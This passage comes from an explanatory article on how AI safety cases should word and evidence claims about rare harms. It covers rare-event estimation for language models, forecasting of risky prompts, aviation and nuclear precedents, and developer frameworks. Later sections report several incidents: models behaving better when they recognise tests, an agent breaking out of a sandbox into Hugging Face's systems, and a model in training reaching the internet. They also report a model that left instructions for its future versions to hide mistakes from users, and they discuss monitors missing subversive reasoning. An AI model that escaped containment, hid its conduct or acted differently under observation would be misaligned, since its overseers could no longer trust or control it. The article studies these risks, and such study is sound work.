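where 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. For a step that is almost certainly unjustified, this gives about 50%, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gives about 0%. Both figures mean that the argument has shown nothing, but a reader could easily take the first for an even chance of safety and the second for near-certain danger. Hafver and colleagues advise against using their formula, because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

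The word "uncertain" avoids this confusion, but it also covers everything from a small gap in the evidence to complete ignorance. The paper responds that nobody should accept an argument that still contains uncertain claims, so assessors should improve it. For a rare harm, that could mean waiting for evidence that no one can collect. The four tests also do not specify how much evidence is enough, which Rudner said should depend on the stakes.

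Three-valued logic also ignores the small doubts that remain about claims it counts as true, so a long safety case can pass even when at least one of its subclaims is probably false, as in the preface paradox. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases, so nobody knows how often a claim that passes turns out to be false.

A developer can use this method together with probabilities. Hafver and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put a probability into the claim itself, such as a failure probability below 10^−3 a year, and assessors can apply the four tests to such a claim. If independent doctors had checked representative conversations, the medical company might have strong knowledge that its assistant's rate of fatal advice is below one in a million, but still have to mark "nobody will die" as uncertain.

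## Experiments on rare behaviour in language models

The medical company needs about 3 million harmless conversations to support a rate of fatal advice below one in a million by ordinary testing. But experimenters can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, read off the probability of every word it might produce, and alter its internal state, none of which they can do with a driverless car on a public road. Several groups have used this access to estimate rates too low to observe with the same number of ordinary tests, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such work "still in its infancy".

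A model's behaviour varies because people ask it different questions and because it usually generates its words partly at random. A test that asks each question only once can miss harm that depends on this randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always produced the most probable next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

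### Estimating how often a model produces a given word

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the model always choose its highest-scoring word, which removed the randomness from its answers. They drew inputs at random from eight simple sources, such as strings of Python code fragments ending in a colon, and estimated how often a particular target word would come next.

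"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured true rates by running three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution. The target outputs had rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, usually too few to produce a target even once.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which tests the model mainly on inputs where the rare event is more likely and then corrects for having done so. For the medical assistant, it could work like this:

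1. The company suspects that fatal answers are most likely when people ask about mixing two particular drugs, as they do in one real conversation in 100,000.
2. It tests 1,000 conversations and makes half of them about the two drugs, which is 50,000 times their real share.
3. Reviewers find 20 fatal answers, all in conversations about the two drugs. Each counts as only 1/50,000 of a fatal answer.
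4. The estimated rate is 20/1,000 × 1/50,000, or 1 in 2.5 million.

Ordinary testing would take 2.5 million conversations, on average, to produce one such answer. The estimate is correct on average for any test mix that gives every kind of conversation some chance of inclusion, but it is not an upper limit. The other 500 conversations contained no fatal answers, and the zero-failure bound shows only that the rate for conversations of that kind is below about 3 in 500. If 1 in 10,000 of all other conversations produced a fatal answer for some unrelated reason, the true rate would be about 250 times the estimate, and the test would probably miss these answers.

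Wu and Hilton automated the choice of test mix. One of their methods calculates how much each word in the input raises the target's score and makes the helpful words more common. Another changes the input one word at a time in a random walk, so it can find words that matter only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. If either method finds no input that produces the target, its estimate is zero.

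They also tried to estimate rates from the model's internals, without finding any such input:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record the internal activity from which it calculates its final scores, as a list of numbers (a vector).
2. Split each vector into a part that lies along a direction favouring the target and a part that contains everything else.
3. Combine each part of one kind with each part of the other, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
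4. Count the share of artificial vectors for which the target has the highest score.

This assumes that the two parts vary independently, and the estimate can be far too high or too low if they do not.

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a rule that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they first adjusted the estimates using known true rates. Importance sampling did better than the method based on the model's internals, which did better than a simple extrapolation from a bell curve.

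Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a company estimating a real risk would not know the true rates. They repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the method based on internals overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method moves artificial vectors towards the target in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each stage. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and the best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. The reference rates were also uncertain, since an output with a rate of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

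Results of zero occurrences are the most dangerous for a safety case, because a company could easily report them as "the assistant never does this" when they mean only that the search found nothing.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how a whole distribution of inputs passes through a network, layer by layer, instead of sampling. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer. So far they have shown this only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

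To estimate the probability of a harm in deployment using importance sampling over inputs, a company has to know how probable each test input is in real use. Wu and Hilton knew their input probabilities exactly because they drew each word of the input independently, but nobody can calculate the probability that a member of the public will type a particular message about their chest pain. Wu and Hilton's target output was also a single word, whereas fatal advice can take many forms.

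### Rare answers to a known question

A company can avoid the problem of input probabilities by fixing the question and estimating how often the model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, which makes harmful answers common. They draw answers from the unsafe version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce.

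With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. For rates around 1 in 10,000, 500 answers were enough. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor may not have. It also relies on another language model to classify answers as harmful, so the estimate omits any harm that model fails to detect.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare harmful answers without using an unsafe version of the model. Their program writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. It gives each answer a weight that compensates for the copying. They tested it on a small model that writes children's stories and, after one opening,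 produces a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, the average estimate from one version of the method was within 1% of this rate. But the standard deviation between runs was about 1.7 times the rate, so a single run could be far off. This version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues also report errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to measure fairly easily by ordinary sampling.

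All these estimates apply to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender:

| Model | Estimated chance of a harmful answer to the original | Same, for the most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |
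| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

Nobody could check the figure of 1 in 200 billion by sampling. Even if the figure is right, a company that reported it would give a very misleading picture of how Phi-4 responds to that kind of request.

To make a claim about the whole assistant, the company has to average the risk over everything people ask. Suppose it samples 1,000 questions at random and estimates the risk of a fatal answer at 1 in a billion for each. If one real question in 100,000 has a 10% chance of a fatal answer, the overall rate is still about 1 in a million, and there is a 99% chance that the sample contains no such question.

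### Forecasting the worst question in deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky such unseen questions will be. They call the chance that a question produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. From a small test set, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw m test questions from the same source as the deployment questions, and estimate p for each.
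2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 question in m should score at least as high as the top one, about 2 in m at least as high as the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of this share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of deployment questions, and convert the score back into a probability.

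Suppose the medical company tests 1,000 questions. The riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal answer, and 1 in 100 questions has a chance of at least 1 in a million. On the straight line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of questions reduces −log p by a third:

| Number of questions | Chance of a fatal answer to the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
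| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 million | about 30% |

If the company had asked the assistant each of the 1,000 questions once, it would almost certainly have seen no fatal answers. But according to this forecast, at least one question asked in the coming year will have a 30% chance of getting a fatal answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability that it would give any useful answer.

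The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

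Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind such a forecast. The line must stay nearly straight up to the deployment size, and the test set must include the kinds of question that will turn out riskiest. They tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic and defined p as the chance that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times as large (2,050 messages).

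They propose training the model itself so that its riskiest questions follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts when they use their own estimates of p. But they split their 7,725 reworded requests at random into test and deployment sets, so almost every original request has rewordings in both. Their results therefore show that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not that it can predict the risk of new subjects. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of predicting what a model will do over a huge number of attempts. It finds that the standard methods have statistical flaws, especially when there is little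 data.

### When a model recognises a test

A claim about deployment also assumes that the model responds to a test question as it would to the same question from a real user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will cause harm less often in tests than in use, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

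Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experiment. How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. If the medical assistant never gives fatal advice in a test it recognises, and it recognises a random 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is about 79% of the real one, which is a small error for a claim about one in a million.

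But perhaps the assistant recognises staged conversations as tests only when they involve dangerous drug combinations. If nearly all fatal advice occurs in conversations about these combinations, the measured rate could be close to zero. Importance sampling could make this problem worse, because it fills the test with unusual conversations. Researchers often measure awareness by looking for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning, which misses any recognition the model does not write down.

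Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model could meet in use. Importance sampling would still have to find an input with a clue that triggers the bad behaviour, which may be practically impossible. They compare this to a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Methods based on a model's internals might similarly estimate a risk without finding the clue, but neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested their methods on models with more than four layers.

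The company can reduce the problem after release by taking its test questions from real conversations, because a question copied exactly from a real user gives the model few signs that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which also helps when people start asking about new subjects. However, the company needs some evidence before it has any real conversations to copy.

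### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

Some experiments measure what people can do with a model's help. Developers can use the results in inability arguments, for example to claim that a model gives novices no "uplift", or added ability, in dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

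With two groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial this small could miss a large effect. Even if the models had doubled a completion rate of 6.6%, the trial would have found no significant difference more than two times out of three.

The individual tasks provide more information, because more people completed some of them. Hong and colleagues estimated from these tasks that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. A safety case could cite the trial as evidence that these models probably less than triple a novice's chance of success on a typical task, but not as evidence that they provide no uplift.

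*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer effect on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But on one benchmark, a set of long virology questions, novices with the models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. A developer who tested only that benchmark could have reported no significant difference and missed a large uplift on the others.

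### What the experiments let a safety case say

These methods give little support to an outright claim that the assistant will not give fatal advice, since even an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed. The experiments are better at undermining such a claim, because one confirmed fatal answer to a question that people really ask is enough to do so, however unusual the test that produced it.

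The company can make a rate claim if it states the conditions. For example, it could estimate that this version of the assistant gives answers that reviewers judge fatal in 1 in 2.5 million conversations like those in last month's records. It should also report how well the method worked where researchers could check it. For full answers, researchers have checked rates of about 1 in 10,000 on models with safety training and 1 in 80,000 on the small story-writing model. Checks near 1 in a billion covered only single words from tiny models. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, so a company that needs an upper limit still needs tests in which no harm occurs.

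Forecasts can also have a track record, which gives some basis for stating confidence in them. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that record carried over to the medical assistant, the company could be 86% confident that its own hundredfold forecast was within a factor of ten. It could not claim the same confidence for a year of 100 million conversations, because forecasting that from 1,000 test questions means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, and Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a factor of about 1,000.

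## How regulators and AI developers word their claims

Aircraft manufacturers have had to make claims about one-in-a-billion failures for decades, and their regulators give them both a phrase and a number to use. British nuclear engineers use a stronger phrase and rely less on the number. AI developers mostly use phrases without numbers.

### "Extremely improbable" failures in aircraft

European and American rules require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all flight controls, to be "extremely improbable". Rushby's *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* explains that this means the failure is not anticipated in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Regulators also give a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour, which the American regulators call one of the "aids to engineering judgment".

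The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the origin of the figure in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on system safety:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident in every million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, so a new design should have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures.
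4. Sharing the total equally among them allows each failure once in a billion hours.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. Rushby expects the Airbus A320 family to fly some multiple of 100 million hours. Over 100 million hours, a failure at exactly the permitted rate has about a 90% chance of never happening, so it is fair not to anticipate it. But if all 100 failures were at the permitted rate, there would be about ten catastrophic accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be about 0.005%. It can therefore be reasonable not to anticipate any particular failure and still expect some of them to happen. The rule works better than this arithmetic suggests because many failures in a real design are much rarer than the limit.

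For hardware, manufacturers combine the failure rates of parts using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. EASA also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer considers that failure.

Regulators treat software differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration conceded in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A (1988) that it was not feasible to assess how many errors remain in software after development and testing. Since testing cannot confirm a rate of 1 in a billion either, manufacturers show that they followed a strict development process, with the most demanding checks for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Although the rule sets a rate, the evidence for software mostly supports an outright claim that the program meets its requirements.

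### Nuclear vessels that must not burst

British nuclear operators make "incredibility of failure" claims for a few components, such as a reactor's steel pressure vessel, because no other safety system could cope if the vessel burst. This is close to asserting that the vessel will not fail, since the operator designs the rest of the plant on the assumption that it will hold. Engineers commonly associate the phrase with a failure rate below about 1 in 10 million per vessel per year, but they cannot establish that figure by counting failures. Even if no vessel had burst in the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, the statistical upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1 in 7,000 per year.

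In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore asks for an especially robust safety case. Someone who knows the evidence must be able to judge that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and that it would tolerate any defects it does have. TAGSI, a British advisory group on structural integrity, proposed organising the evidence under four headings:

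- **Design and manufacture:** The operator used proven materials and methods.
- **Functional testing:** The vessel has withstood more than its working pressure.
- **Failure analysis:** Engineers have calculated how large a crack it could tolerate.
- **Forewarning:** Inspections and monitoring would reveal a problem in time.

Suppose that inspectors can reliably find any crack at least 10 mm deep, and that a crack of that size could grow by 2 mm during the life of the plant. ONR's assessments of new reactor designs have aimed for a safety margin of about two, so the vessel would have to withstand a crack 24 mm deep.

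One kind of evidence can make up for the failure of another. In 2012, inspectors found about 8,000 flaws in the vessel of Belgium's Doel 3 reactor, left over from its manufacture. After long shutdowns and extensive analysis, the Belgian regulator accepted that the vessel could tolerate them and allowed the reactor to restart. The developer of a language model can offer tests and monitoring, but has no comparable way to calculate the largest flaw the model could tolerate.

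### How both kinds of claim failed for the Therac-25

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the machine's history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

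AECL repeatedly claimed that its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could not overdose a patient. After the first accident, at a hospital in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers said it could not. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused a patient's injury, and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred elsewhere. The machine had overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. In March 1986, it gave a fatal overdose to a patient in Tyler, Texas, and AECL's engineers again told the hospital that an overdose was impossible.

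In a 1983 fault tree, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL had excluded software errors from the analysis on the grounds that it had tested the programs extensively.

The overdoses at Tyler came from a software error. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, part of the machine could remain set for X-rays while another part was set for electrons. An earlier model contained the same error, but its hardware blocked the dangerous beam. AECL left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The last accident, also at Yakima, came from a different error, in which the program skipped a safety check whenever a counter returned to zero.

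After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a switch and changed the design around it. AECL then claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it still did not know what had caused the accident.

Adding the risk that the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues recommend, would have greatly changed the result. If the software had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and such an error would cause an overdose in 1 in 10,000 treatments, the software alone would have contributed a risk of 1 in 10 million. That is 10,000 times the figure for selecting the wrong energy. AECL left this possibility out of both its outright claims and its probabilities, so rewording one as the other would not have protected anybody.

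### Anthropic's verbal ratings

AI developers have no established standard for wording claims about a catastrophe, so each writes its own documents. Rushby suspects that safety arguments written from scratch for a single system are not challenged enough, and would prefer that engineers turn established standards into safety arguments.

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of arguments for future safety cases. It considered a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". It said the conclusion of a safety case should ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying the system.

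Anthropic's later reports describe risk in words rather than figures. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it assessed the risk that the model would take harmful actions of its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and called that risk very low but not completely negligible. It also attached a confidence level to an outright claim, writing that it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. In 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

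A rating such as "very low" could describe how often a harm happens or how strongly the company doubts that it will happen. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, it is best understood as a statement of confidence without a number. Readers can tell that "very low" is better than "low", but not whether a move from one to the other means the risk rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 or to 1 in 100. The public also tends to read such words as closer to even odds than the writers intend, as Budescu and colleagues found with climate reports.

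Verbal ratings still have one advantage over outright claims, because a company can switch to a higher-risk rating when its evidence gets worse. If Anthropic had written "this model will not cause a catastrophe" about Opus 5, its only options for reporting a small increase in risk for Opus 5.5 would have been to repeat the sentence or drop it. If each rating had numerical boundaries, outsiders could also judge the size of the change. A board might approve one model at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and reject the next at 1 in 100, but it would have little reason to treat 1 in 5,000 very differently from 1 in 10,000.

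### What OpenAI means by "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Like "acceptably safe", "sufficiently minimized" is an outright claim that depends on an unstated number.

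Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes the company as saying it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities".

OpenAI declined to assert that Astra lacked the capability but did not assert that Astra had it, so its statement fits none of the three forms of claim. A company could have written the same words whether it thought the probability that Astra had the capability was 2% or 60%. A regulator would need that percentage to know how worried to be.

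OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Doubt therefore leads to more safeguards, and the burden of proof is on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues want. But someone still has to decide how small the doubt must be for a capability to count as ruled out. The written rule would allow a limit of 10% as well as one of 0.1%.

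It is also hard to rule out a capability through testing. OpenAI treats a one-off test of what a model can do as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model. For example, a model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks today might solve 60% with better tools. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a lower bound cannot do this by itself. OpenAI therefore has to add a safety margin, and the strength of its argument depends on how well it can justify the size of that margin.

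OpenAI's framework divides most major risks into three tiers. At the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Saying that a model is below this tier is an outright claim about its capabilities. It does not give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people try and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for these risks, but it assigns no probabilities to the tiers.

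In an earlier announcement, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "no evidence" that deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. This is a claim about the company's evidence, so it could be true even if the models were dangerous. OpenAI also reported that the training method Feakins and colleagues discuss cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, though it warned that the models might have recognised the tests. These rates are more useful than "no evidence" because other researchers can repeat the tests and argue about how well they represent real use.

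### What the EU code requires

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks from their most capable models. They may use numbers, words or both. For example, a developer may give a percentage range for the probability and an amount in euros for the damage, or rate a risk "moderate".

Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers and justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. The justification must cover the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary for the code, OpenAI promises to document such a justification.

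The last requirement is especially useful for outright claims. A medical company that writes "the assistant will not issue prescriptions" would have to add, for instance, that this no longer holds if a hospital connects the assistant to its prescribing system. The hospital would then know when to stop relying on the claim, but not how sure the company was of it. A signatory can meet the code's requirements without publishing a probability of harm.

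### When the sandbox failed

Developers often test dangerous capabilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from other people's computers. A safety case for such a test could argue that the model will not attack outsiders because it cannot reach them. The claim that the medical assistant cannot issue prescriptions also relies on isolation.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* reports that Hugging Face traced the intrusion to an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that, for the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain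 highly capable models.

Isolation failed again on 20 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account of the incident, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

On Smith's theory, an isolated design gives normic support to the claim that a model will not attack outsiders, because any escape would need an explanation. Each of these failures presumably had an explanation, but it came too late to support a claim made beforehand. Two failures in less than three months also show that an assessor should assign a substantial probability to isolation failing, at least for models good at finding weaknesses in networks.

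OpenAI now combines sandboxes with monitoring, training the model to behave well, and other controls, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Like two versions of the same program, a sandbox and a monitor may not fail independently, because a model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. OpenAI would need to measure how often the monitor misses attempts that get past the sandbox, and could then state the combined figure as a rate claim.

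### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

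Calling safety cases an aspiration makes no claim about how safe any training run is. The guidelines mostly describe what a company should do. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. These rules are useful, but a manager still needs to know how much doubt justifies a veto. Two managers could read the same safety case, both estimate a 2% chance of an escape, and vote differently.

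In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks following the whole list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about safety arguments that list the remaining risks one by one. Rushby shares this worry about lists of hazards, and demands separate evidence that the list is complete.

Mowshowitz also quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and promises to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan thinks OpenAI should instead guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. He wants an outright claim, whereas OpenAI's promise is closer to a rate of incidents that it leaves unstated. Mowshowitz replies that some expected damage is acceptable if it is certain to stay within what OpenAI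 can pay for and OpenAI does pay. He thinks the situation could be very different if the damage could be catastrophic.

Heelan's guarantee would be valuable if a company could support it, but a sincere promise does not make an escape less likely. OpenAI would need limits on both the probability of an escape and the damage it could do. If it had good evidence for neither limit, even someone who prefers probabilities to guarantees could reasonably agree with Heelan that the training should wait.

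By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. It wrote that its stricter requirements slow down releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". OpenAI did not state its confidence before or after the change, so the increase could be from 50% to 60% or from 99% to 99.9%. OpenAI also judges at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, which is an outright claim.

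Some of OpenAI's claims are much easier to check than others. IT之家 reports that the company has built a system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. An outside assessor could give the order 300 times at random moments. If the system met the limit every time, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 100 attempts, provided the trials were independent and resembled a real emergency. The test would not show whether anyone would notice a problem and give the order in time.

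### The four claims Apollo Research will assess

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, which will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, they are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

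| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion." | Finding that the training rewarded subversion |
| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." | One strong test in which a model attempts it |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." | One attempt in the period covered |
| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable." | A case in which nobody could have detected the reasoning |

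(Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) All four are outright claims with no probability attached. None is a prediction that a model will not attempt subversion in future, although a developer could use them to argue for that in a safety case.

The claim about training will be hard to establish, because training can encourage behaviour that nobody meant to reward. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier finding that, during training, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions telling its future versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. If that counts as subversion, an assessor would want to know whether the training had rewarded it. Whether the finding is relevant to Apollo's assessment depends on which models and periods OpenAI and Apollo have agreed to cover.

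If strong tests found no failures, they would directly support the claim about testing, and the company could use the zero-failure bound to add a claim about the failure rate. The result would be much weaker evidence about real use if the models detected that they were being tested.

The claim about internal use concerns past events, so records could in principle show whether it is true, but assessors can count only detected attempts. If monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, four attempts would all go unnoticed about 6% of the time, so a record showing no attempts is still compatible with four. With a 95% detection rate, even a single attempt would go unnoticed only 5% of the time.

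Apollo needs to know how often monitors detect the reasoning behind subversion before it can interpret a clean record. "Would be detectable" is too vague, because monitors may miss reasoning they could have detected. Apollo could plant known examples of subversive reasoning in the records and report how many the monitors found, such as 190 out of 200. That rate would apply only to examples of that kind, and a capable model might hide its reasoning better than the people who wrote them. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes models that can evade monitoring of their reasoning. If a model reached that tier, the claim about detectability would be false, and a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence.

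Apollo has not published any results. According to UA.News, Apollo did not say when the pilot would begin. It plans to publish two reports covering its conclusions, its methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. If it has to remove the evidence for the claim that "models have not attempted subversion", readers would particularly need to know how confident Apollo was and how many attempts it might have missed.

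Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. He also points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. However, OpenAI will give Transluce some of its safety case documentation, so an outsider will see part of the argument as well as the tests.

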